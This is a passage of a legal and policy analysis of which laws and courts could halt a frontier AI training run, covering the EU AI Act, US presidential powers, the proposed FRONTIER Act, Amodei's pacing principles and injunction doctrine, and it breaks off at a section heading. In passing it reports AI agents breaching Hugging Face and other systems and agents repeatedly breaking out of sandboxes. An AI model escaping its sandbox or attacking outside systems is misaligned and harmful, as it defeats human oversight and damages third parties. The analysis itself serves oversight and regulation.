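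Article 93 also allows the Commission's AI Office to open a structured dialogue with a company before making a request. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. For example, a developer wanting to avoid a recall might offer to suspend a training run until it has installed specified safeguards. After the decision, the developer could no longer withdraw that offer by editing its safety framework.

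### Does the AI Act reach an unreleased model?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Read literally, it lets a company train a dangerous new model in its laboratory without any duty under the act until it sells the model. Under the preamble, a model also appears exempt if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach might well qualify, although its agents did affect outsiders.

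The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the law applies more broadly. They treat a model's life cycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including the provider's later training, before or after release. Article 55 requires companies to assess the risks of development, and the preamble refers to measures along the model's entire life cycle. It would be odd to require safeguards during development if the law never applied then.

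The Commission's reading supports ordering a halt, but Article 2(8) supports the developer's case against one. The Commission's guidelines cannot override the regulation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it definitively. A reasonable compromise depends on whether the model is already on the market. If a company continues to train a model that it sells in Europe, the new run is part of a regulated product's life cycle, and the exclusion for work before release no longer fits. If the model is entirely new, the exclusion applies until release, though the company may then have to account for how it managed risk during training.

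Signatories have accepted a code that expressly covers development, so they would look inconsistent if they argued that development was outside the Commission's authority. But they signed the code as a way of complying with the act, and they could argue that the code cannot create duties where the act creates none.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds legal uncertainty about the scope of even the narrower duty to report incidents, which may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Commission cannot ask for safeguards during a run if it does not know that something has gone wrong.

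### What the President could order alone

In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize them, because a President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson's influential concurrence added that the President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the President make seizures in labour disputes and decided against it.

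A President who ordered a developer to stop training would need to cite a statute, and the most promising is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the President give defence contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities as necessary to promote the national defence, which it defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Government lawyers could argue that a data centre is a facility, and that taking its capacity away from a dangerous training run protects power grids and hospitals.

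The argument is inventive but strained. Allocation normally means directing scarce resources to a national need, whereas a halt might leave the chips idle. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so the government would first have to confirm that they were still in force.

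The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis for demanding information than for ordering a halt. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require reports from companies training very large models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials could use a new reporting order to learn which runs had crossed a threshold, but they would need another power to stop one.

Emergency economic powers are a weaker basis for ordering a halt. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and it covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An American company training a model in Texas with American staff is mainly a domestic matter. Foreign shareholders or a foreign plot to steal the weights might give the government grounds to use the act, but it would more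 naturally respond with an order against the foreigners. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets the President regulate imports. The Court would probably not read an unstated power over domestic research into the same act.

The voluntary review that Trump created by executive order on 2 June 2026 provides no such power either. It gives the government up to 30 days with a participating company's model before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that a mandatory process would probably need legislation except for companies selling to the government. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the White House said overseeing all new models would be overreach with "chilling effects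 on free speech and innovation".

It may be wise to limit any power to halt training. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told O'Brien that even the voluntary system gave the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion, which the government could use against companies it was fighting. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. A general power to halt training would be even more open to such abuse unless Congress set a test for using it and gave the company a quick hearing.

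### The FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders

The bill that comes closest to doing this is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the procedure would work as follows:

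1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer receives notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent to allow it. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order requires the written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. Every order states its reasons, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must end the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed.
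4. The developer may demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for one violation lasting the full 45 days of a provisional order. Wilful violations would also be crimes.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is drafted so that the word "imminent" is less of an obstacle to action than usual. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass injury or damage on nearly the same scale as in SB 53. On a literal reading, the risk must be present or impending, but the injury may still be some way off. The Secretary could therefore act on a model that has a dangerous ability today and no safeguards,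 without predicting when it will hurt anyone. A developer would object that every material risk is present in this sense, so this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant. A court might agree with the developer, and Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the term more fully.

Like SB 53, the bill would require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce this. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of both probability and magnitude. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

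Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) welcomes the power to turn a model off but finds gaps in the provisions that support it. The outside checkers of only about five companies would have to refer dangers to the Secretary. The bill gives the department no subpoena power and no money for the work, and the official in charge would have no fixed term. These gaps matter because a Secretary who has to justify an order at a hearing needs evidence that the developer may not volunteer. Reporting would improve somewhat, since a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury.

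Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill passed, a President who used the Defense Production Act instead would be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. This argument is weaker while the bill is pending, because Congress has not rejected a power to halt training. But the sponsors plainly thought the government needed a new statute.

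### Prospects in the next Congress

In September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

A dispute about state law has already changed the text. The July version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. California could then have lost the statute that requires developers to follow their frameworks. Violating that statute is the unlawful practice that might support an injunction. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November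 under which more protective state laws would survive. The full text was still unavailable ten days later.

Technology companies still want a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a panel in December that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers' point about small businesses applies less to frontier training, because these laws cover only companies that can afford enormous runs. A large developer can also follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, unless two states have incompatible rules.

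A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain.

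The November elections improved the odds of a federal law, but one is still not likely soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Under the Senate's current rules, they still need four Republican votes to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. The White House has opposed much milder measures. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that a state bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

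### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the benefits are large. Yet parts of his plan would allow a regulator to stop particular training runs. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

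- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed unacceptable risk.
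- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

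The plan goes further than Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, at least as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described it. That proposal, modeled on the inspection of aircraft before they enter service, would have let a government agency block or pull models that posed unacceptable risk.

The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It is not itself a pause in training, because engineers could continue to train the next model with older tools while they waited. If each generation had to wait 90 days before working on the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic already applies to itself would allow 26.

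The second and fifth principles apply more directly to halting a run. Under the fifth, an official would compare a model's abilities with its safeguards, as in Company A's commitment, without having to predict an attack. But Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, and any law's success would depend on them. Legislators would have to set those values and decide how to measure whether safety had kept up with ability.

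Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. Casar thinks the plan is too weak because it slows the most dangerous systems instead of banning them. A ban would avoid arguments about each training run, but someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, probably before anyone had built one.

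The opposite complaint is that the plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, arguing that Amodei explains how to keep AI under control but not how to control the people with the kill switch (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He added that leading companies would write the rules and shut out competitors. Time limits, published reasons and a prompt hearing of the kind in the FRONTIER Act would partly answer the complaint about official power. The complaint about competition is harder to dismiss. The rules would exempt smaller companies, but a start-up that grew to frontier size would face rules that its established rivals had helped to shape.

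A related objection concerns Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to an earlier essay in September, doubted whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A leader gains if everybody slows down together. That is a reason to let an independent agency set the thresholds, as Amodei's own plan would, but it does not show that the thresholds are a bad idea.

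### Company A's position under each law

If Company A has revenue above $500 million, trains above California's computing threshold, and included the cyber commitment in its published framework, it is violating SB 53 by continuing the run. Its own test result proves most of the case. The attorney general can seek a fine and has a reasonable argument for an injunction under the unfair competition law. If the commitment were only in a separate pledge, the duty to comply with the framework would not cover it, and the attorney general would have to rely on the ban on misleading safety statements.

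If Company A is adding RL to a model that it already sells in Europe, the Commission can evaluate the model and ask for the isolated network and the monitoring as measures to reduce risk. If the model is new and unreleased, Company A will rely on Article 2(8), probably successfully unless a court prefers the Commission's view of the life cycle.

No federal official has a clear power to stop the run. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary that power, but the Secretary would have to show at a hearing that a dangerous ability without safeguards is a "present" catastrophic risk. The two promised safeguards could serve as the conditions for lifting the order.

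### Who may fine, block or stop

| Law or proposal | Who may fine? | Who may block a release? | Who may stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Nobody under the act itself | Nobody under the act itself; perhaps a court, under the unfair competition law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The express ban did not survive | Perhaps a court, if the illegality is repeated or persistent |
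| EU AI Act | Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | Arguably the Commission, as a measure to reduce risk; weakest for an unreleased model |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers | Penalties exist for breaking a valid order | Doubtful for a domestic model | Doubtful; no court has approved such a use |
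| FRONTIER Act (pending) | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general; up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles (proposal only) | For legislators to decide | Regulator | Regulator, for unacceptable risk or a crossed threshold without matching safety |

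## Asking a court to act before harm occurs

No American law now in force expressly lets an official halt a training run, so anyone who wants one stopped quickly has to persuade a judge. Because a complicated trial can last longer than the run, the claimant will ask for a preliminary injunction. The judge will have to decide with incomplete evidence and could wrongly grant or deny the injunction.

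### The federal test

Federal courts apply the four-part test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). A claimant must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardship is in its favour; and
4. the order would serve the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups sued to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because the noise could injure whales and dolphins. They argued that the Navy should first have prepared an environmental impact statement, which federal agencies must write before major actions that significantly affect the environment. A trial judge let the exercises continue under six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them, including one that required it to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came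 within 2,200 yards. The appeals court upheld both, reasoning that a claimant with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

The Supreme Court found that standard too lenient, because irreparable harm has to be likely, not merely possible, and it lifted the two restrictions. It added that the Navy would have won even if the groups had proved likely harm, because the need to train sailors to find enemy submarines outweighed the injury to the animals.

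The Court considered it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, and so was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". Someone seeking to stop a training run could cite this remark to argue that harm is likely, because training a model with unprecedented cyber abilities looks much more like a new activity. But the Court did not say that novelty lowers the standard, so the claimant would still have to prove that harm is likely.

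Developers will probably cite *Winter* on national security. The Court deferred to senior Navy officers who had explained in detail how the restrictions would damage their training. A company's general claim that America must stay ahead in AI is not comparable evidence, though testimony from defence officials about a particular model might be. The Court also wrote that military interests do not always prevail.

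*Winter* also weakens any argument by claimants that OpenAI and Anthropic could tolerate a court-ordered pause because both voluntarily paused some training in 2026. The appeals court had similarly reasoned that the Navy could cope with a larger shutdown zone because it had sometimes switched off its sonar voluntarily. The Supreme Court replied that those shutdowns had happened at tactically unimportant moments. A developer could likewise argue that it had paused at a convenient time and that a judge would not choose one.

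Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that a claimant who is very likely to win should not have to prove as high a likelihood of harm. Some federal courts still use a limited sliding scale. The appeals court that covers California may allow an injunction when the claimant raises serious legal questions and would suffer much more without an injunction than the defendant would with one, but it still requires likely irreparable harm. This approach helps a claimant whose legal theory is untested, but not one who can show only that an accident is possible.

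### Easier tests for public officials

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024) that a federal agency has to meet the same four-part test unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Starbucks had fired workers in Memphis after they announced plans to form a union and invited a television crew into their store. The National Labor Relations Board sought an order reinstating them while it decided their case. Lower courts agreed after asking only whether there was reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, and whether the order was "just and proper", the phrase in the statute.

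The Supreme Court held that this phrase did not replace the usual test. It gave trademark law as an example of a statute that does change the test, because Congress has told judges to presume irreparable harm once a trademark owner shows that it will probably win. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the test's four parts applied, but thought judges should apply them in light of Congress's goals.

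The FTC has a better argument than the labour board for an easier injunction test, because section 13(b) does not mention irreparable harm. A developer could answer that the statute's silence is not a clear command from Congress. A new AI law could avoid this dispute by stating that a judge may halt a training run without finding that harm is likely.

States can set easier tests for their own officials. The Supreme Court of California set that state's test in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). IT Corporation ran a hazardous waste site under a county permit. The county understood the permit to cover mainly geothermal and pesticide waste, but its planning director found that about 66% of the waste the site took in over two months came from other industries. The county argued that it didn't need to prove actual harm, while the company wanted the judge to weigh its losses against the county's.

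Under the court's test, if a law specifically provides for injunctions and a public body shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The judge must compare the actual harms on each side only if the defendant shows that the order would cause it "grave or irreparable harm". IT Corporation stood to lose substantial revenue, but it could still accept the permitted waste. The court did not consider that loss grave enough and upheld the injunction.

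This presumption could matter a great deal in a suit by California's attorney general. SB 53 alone would not trigger the presumption, but the unfair competition law provides for injunctions. In *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020), a California appeals court applied the presumption in a case based partly on that law and upheld an order against two ride-hailing companies that had treated their drivers as independent contractors. A developer would argue that falling behind in AI is much worse than losing ordinary revenue. But it could keep selling its existing models during a pause, much as IT Corporation could keep accepting permitted waste.

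An order to install live monitoring would require the developer to act. According to the law firm Severson, a later California decision applied the presumption to such orders too, although judges still examine them more closely.

Even under an easier test, a decision can take months. Imperial County sued in February 1981, and the judge heard the motion on nine days between May and July and issued the order in August. A claimant who cannot wait that long can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge may issue within hours. In federal court, an order made without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for a similar period. That may be enough time to install a missing safeguard. A judge who has heard only one side will want convincing evidence of an emergency.

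### Feared harm that nobody could measure

*Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit in 1975, is probably the most useful American precedent for acting on an uncertain danger. Reserve processed iron ore on the shore of Lake Superior and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste into the lake every day. The federal government and three states alleged that the waste contained asbestos-like fibres. Asbestos was known to cause cancer in workers who inhaled it, but nobody knew whether drinking the fibres was also dangerous.

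The trial lasted nine months and included more than 100 witnesses. Experts compared tissue from deceased Duluth residents who had drunk lake water for at least 15 years with tissue from people in Houston, whose water contained no such fibres. They found virtually no fibres in the Duluth samples that they could attribute to the plant. This did not reassure the trial judge, who noted in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* that asbestos diseases do not increase significantly until 15 to 20 years after exposure begins, and that nobody could yet quantify the hazard. In April 1974 he ordered the discharges to stop at once, which effectively closed the plant.

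The appeals court agreed that action was needed but disagreed about the timing. It could not say that harm was more likely than not, and it found no imminent danger. But it reasoned that judges should consider the consequences of a harm together with its probability, and that a reasonable medical concern justified precautions. It gave Reserve a reasonable time to start disposing of its waste on land, and required faster action on the plant's air emissions because the evidence of danger from them was stronger. The judges took account of the company's 3,367 employees and its offer to spend $243 million on the changes. Reserve continued discharging waste into the lake until 1980.

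A claimant against an AI developer could use *Reserve Mining* to argue for safeguards, or for a short pause while engineers install them, but the case is much less helpful for an indefinite halt. The judges also relied on a water pollution law that covered discharges "endangering" public health, which they read to include potential harm. The company had also broken several specific pollution rules. The court ruled after a full trial, 33 years before *Winter*, so the case does not show that a federal judge today could stop an activity at the preliminary stage because of an unproved risk.

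The case also shows how a statute can make an earlier undertaking easier to enforce. Under Minnesota law, breaking a "stipulation agreement" with the state's pollution agency was a public nuisance, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. A similar law for AI would let an official enforce a developer's undertaking without separately proving that the breach was dangerous. Reserve had signed a stipulation agreement and tried to use it as a defence to the air pollution claims. The judges held that the agreement did not prevent an order to reduce the emissions, because evidence of the health risk had emerged after the signing. A court could likewise refuse to accept a developer's own safety framework as proof that a training run is acceptable.

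In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the harm was also in the future, but the claimants' experts were more certain about it. SCA had state permits and buried toxic chemical waste at a site partly inside a small Illinois village and above an abandoned coal mine. The village's experts testified that the ground would sink as the mine collapsed, allowing chemicals to escape, and that some of the chemicals could explode or burn if they mixed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and remove the waste.

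The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the whole order because it considered a substantial injury highly probable and saw no reason to wait for it. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought a lower probability should be enough when the possible harm is severe. His view would help someone who fears a catastrophe from AI, but he wrote only for himself. The majority's reasoning better fits a case where the developer's own logs show agents repeatedly breaking out of their sandboxes and nobody has fixed the cause.

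### When skipping a required procedure was enough

A claimant can sometimes avoid arguing about the size of a danger by showing that the defendant skipped a step the law required before the activity began. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), University of California scientists planned to spray crops with bacteria they had genetically altered to reduce frost damage. The National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, had approved the experiment, but an activist group feared that the bacteria would spread beyond the field.

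The federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread, and upheld an order stopping the experiment until it did. The court did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. It also lifted a broader order that had barred the agency from approving other experiments of this type. Field trials of frost-resistant bacteria went ahead in 1987.

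The Supreme Court took a narrower approach in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The Department of Agriculture had removed its restrictions on alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. Conventional growers feared that the new plants would cross-pollinate with theirs. A trial judge found that the department should have prepared an environmental impact statement, so he cancelled its decision. He also prohibited almost all planting of the alfalfa nationwide and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until the statement was complete.

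The Supreme Court held that the last two orders went too far. Cancelling the decision had already made it unlawful to plant the crop without the department's permission, and the growers could sue again if the department allowed limited planting that threatened them. The Court rejected any presumption that a judge should issue an injunction whenever an agency skips an environmental study. The department later completed its study and lifted the restrictions in 2011.

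*Winter* also involved a missing study. The Supreme Court noted that the groups claimed the law required the Navy to write one, not to stop using sonar. A judge could order the study without interrupting the exercises.

State courts may give more weight to procedure. In 2023, a California appeals court decided that a public utility had almost certainly broken the state's environmental review law when it granted land rights for a water pipeline. Perkins Coie's *Preliminary Injunctions in CEQA Cases Require an Evaluation of Harm* explains that the court overturned the trial judge's refusal to halt the pipeline and told the judge to reconsider, counting harm to the public's interest in informed decisions as well as any physical damage.

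None of this helps if the court cannot hear the case. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), two men sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it would create black holes or other exotic matter that could destroy the Earth, and argued that the US government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Physicists had published safety reviews that found no danger, but the judge dismissed the suit without needing to choose between the experts. She ruled that the American environmental law did not apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. An appeals court agreed in 2010, adding that a speculative fear did not give the remaining claimant a right to sue.

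These cases suggest that courts are most likely to halt an activity over a missed procedure when the law requires the procedure before the activity starts, its result could change the decision to proceed, and the order stops only that activity. Courts are less likely to do so when a halt would damage an important public interest or a milder order would solve the problem.

A private developer needs no federal approval to train a model, so there is usually no environmental study to demand. The closest equivalent is a rule in the developer's own published framework requiring a named test before further training. SB 53 would require the developer to follow that rule. The developer might cite *Winter* and offer to perform the test while the run continues. That would be reasonable if the test were needed only for documentation. But if the test was meant to decide whether training should continue,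 finishing it after the run would be useless, and a judge would have good reason to order a pause.

### Posner's formula

The California judges in *IT Corp.* described the aim of the whole exercise as minimising the harm that a mistaken interim decision may cause. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, turned the same idea into a formula. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had ended its agreement with a distributor, and the distributor wanted the agreement to continue until trial. Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if:

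P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the claimant is right and would win at trial. Hp is the harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The expected harm from wrongly refusing is P × Hp, and the expected harm from wrongly granting is (1 − P) × Hd. The judge chooses the ruling with the smaller expected harm.

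Posner's court upheld the injunction by two votes to one. Posner presented the formula as a summary of the existing test. The dissenting judge, Luther Swygert, worried that it would make a decision that depends on judgement look precise. Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, but doing so shows what the two sides in a dispute over a training run disagree about.

#### A six-week pause in figures

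Suppose a claimant wants to stop a run for six weeks, and the judge thinks it has a 30% chance of winning at trial. All the figures here are invented. The developer has 100,000 chips, which cost $2 an hour each and would stand idle for 42 days:

100,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 42 days = about $0.2 billion

The developer also expects to lose $1.3 billion because it will release the model later. Hd is therefore $1.5 billion. The claimant needs Hp to be large enough that:

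0.3 × Hp > 0.7 × $1.5 billion = $1.05 billion

The break-even value of Hp is $3.5 billion, which equals the expected loss from a 0.35% chance of losing $1 trillion. On these figures, a judge who followed the formula would grant the pause if it removed more than a 0.35% chance of such a loss.

The break-even point depends heavily on the strength of the legal case:

| Chance that the claimant is right | Break-even value of Hp | Equivalent chance of a $1 trillion loss |
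|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13.5 billion | 1.35% |
| 30% | $3.5 billion | 0.35% |
| 60% | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| 90% | $0.17 billion | 0.017% |

Both sides can easily misstate the other inputs. The developer should count only the revenue it would lose. If customers paid six weeks later, most of the $1.3 billion would eventually arrive, and Hd would be much closer to the $0.2 billion for idle chips. The claimant should count only the harm that the pause would prevent, so a pause that just postponed the same danger by six weeks would be worth very little. If a six-week pause to improve security reduced the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1% to 0.8%, it would prevent an average of $2 billion in harm, not $10 billion. That is below the $3.5 billion break-even point, so the judge should refuse.

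#### Why readers disagree about the result

Supporters consider this reasoning ordinary prudence. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and engineers design dams for floods that may come once in a thousand years. The appeals court in *Reserve Mining* also considered the probability of harm together with its consequences, and Justice Ryan said much the same in *Wilsonville*.

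Critics reply that a claimant can satisfy the formula by imagining a bigger disaster. If the feared loss is $1,000 trillion, a claimant with a 30% chance of winning the case needs only about a one in 286,000 chance of disaster to stop the run. No expert can distinguish a chance of one in 286,000 from one in 50 million for an event that has never happened. A claimant could have made the same argument against the Large Hadron Collider, or could make it against almost any powerful new technology.

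The developer could also claim a speculative disaster, such as a 0.15% chance that the pause would let a reckless rival take the lead and cause a $1 trillion loss. That would add $1.5 billion to Hd and double the break-even value of Hp to $7 billion. The judge would then be comparing two guesses, and might rule for the side whose lawyer imagined the greater harm.

The critics are right that the formula is only as reliable as the evidence for its inputs, so a court should demand evidence for each number while still considering the size of the harm. In *Reserve Mining*, the judges had evidence of a known carcinogen and a medical theory that experts accepted as reasonable. A claimant in an AI case could use the Hugging Face breach to show that agents under test can attack other companies' systems. The breach doesn't prove a chance of a $1 trillion loss, but it might support an estimate such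 as a 25% chance of a $5 billion attack on a cloud provider. The expected loss would then be $1.25 billion, which is enough to satisfy the formula if the claimant has a 60% chance of winning.

The formula also does not excuse a federal judge from applying *Winter*, which requires that harm be likely. A 0.35% chance of harm does not meet that standard, and a claimant with a 30% chance of winning will usually fail the first part of the test as well. The formula is more useful in a state court that has discretion to balance the harms, or for deciding how long a pause should last once the claimant has met the basic requirements.

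The same cost figures affect whether a private claimant can afford an injunction. A federal judge normally requires the claimant to post security, which would compensate the defendant if the injunction proved to be a mistake. Few nonprofits could post $1.5 billion. Some judges accept a small amount in public interest cases, and the federal government does not have to post security.

### What an earlier commitment adds

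A safety commitment can improve a claimant's case even if nobody can enforce it as a promise. It does so in three ways.

**Evidence of a reasonable standard.** In a claim for negligence or nuisance, a judge or jury may have to decide what a careful developer would have done. A company's own rule is evidence of that, but it isn't conclusive, because a developer may sincerely promise more than the law requires and because treating such rules as conclusive would give companies a reason to write weaker ones. A standard that many companies have accepted carries more weight. The Seoul clause on not developing a model might qualify because sixteen companies agreed to it, though each set its own thresholds. A developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals had also ignored the clause. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking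 working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not supply radios.

Courts generally allow a claimant to use a party's own statements against it. If a developer has written that a model with a certain ability is too dangerous to train without an isolated network, the developer will struggle to dismiss the same concern as speculative. But it can fairly respond that it set the threshold cautiously, well below the point at which it expected harm, so crossing the threshold does not prove that harm is about to occur.

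American evidence rules usually stop a claimant from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was careless beforehand, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The rule does not cover commitments that a company published before the accident, but it may cover OpenAI's pauses after the July breach if an injured party sues over the breach.

When a commitment specifies a trigger score and safeguards, the judge does not have to predict what a model will do and can more easily write a short order. The developer's losses can also carry less weight, because judges tend to have less sympathy for hardship that a party brought on itself, and a company that promised to stop at a threshold could have budgeted for the delay.

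A commitment affects Posner's formula mainly by raising P, provided that some law gives it force. In the invented example, raising P from 30% to 60% cuts the break-even harm from $3.5 billion to $1 billion, without any new prediction about AI. A commitment with no legal force may still support a higher estimate of Hp, since the developer knew its model well when it set the threshold.

A safety commitment cannot replace a legal claim. If the claimant has no chance of winning on the merits, a court should not order a pause, however terrible the feared disaster is. A commitment also cannot give a right to sue to someone whose only injury is worry, or show that a pause would reduce the danger. In federal court, the claimant must also show that irreparable harm is likely, although a contract clause agreeing that a breach would cause such harm may help.

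### Company A before a judge

California's attorney general would have a good chance of stopping Company A's run if the cyber commitment was part of its published framework and the judge accepted the argument for an injunction under the unfair competition law. The *IT Corp.* presumption would then apply, so Company A would have to show that a pause would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the attorney general would not have to predict an attack.

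If the engineers could install both safeguards in two weeks, the pause would cost about $0.5 billion at the rate in the earlier example. With a 90% chance that the attorney general is right, the break-even harm is about $56 million, so a 6% chance of a $1 billion attack would justify the pause. A judge could consider that estimate without assessing the risk that civilisation will end.

A software host that sued in federal court because it feared an attack would have a much weaker case. It would need its own legal claim and proof that irreparable harm was likely, even though no expert can say whether the agents will ever attack anyone. Its case would be stronger if Company A's logs showed the agents probing the host's systems.

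## The 2026 lawsuits to stop model development, and the defences

Between September and November 2026, three groups of claimants asked American courts to stop or restrict the development of AI models. Florida's attorney general filed first, eight other states followed, and then four nonprofits sued five developers at once. None of the cases has reached trial, so the claims below are still allegations. All three groups rely much more on executives' warnings and past incidents than on anything a company signed.

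### Florida's motion against OpenAI

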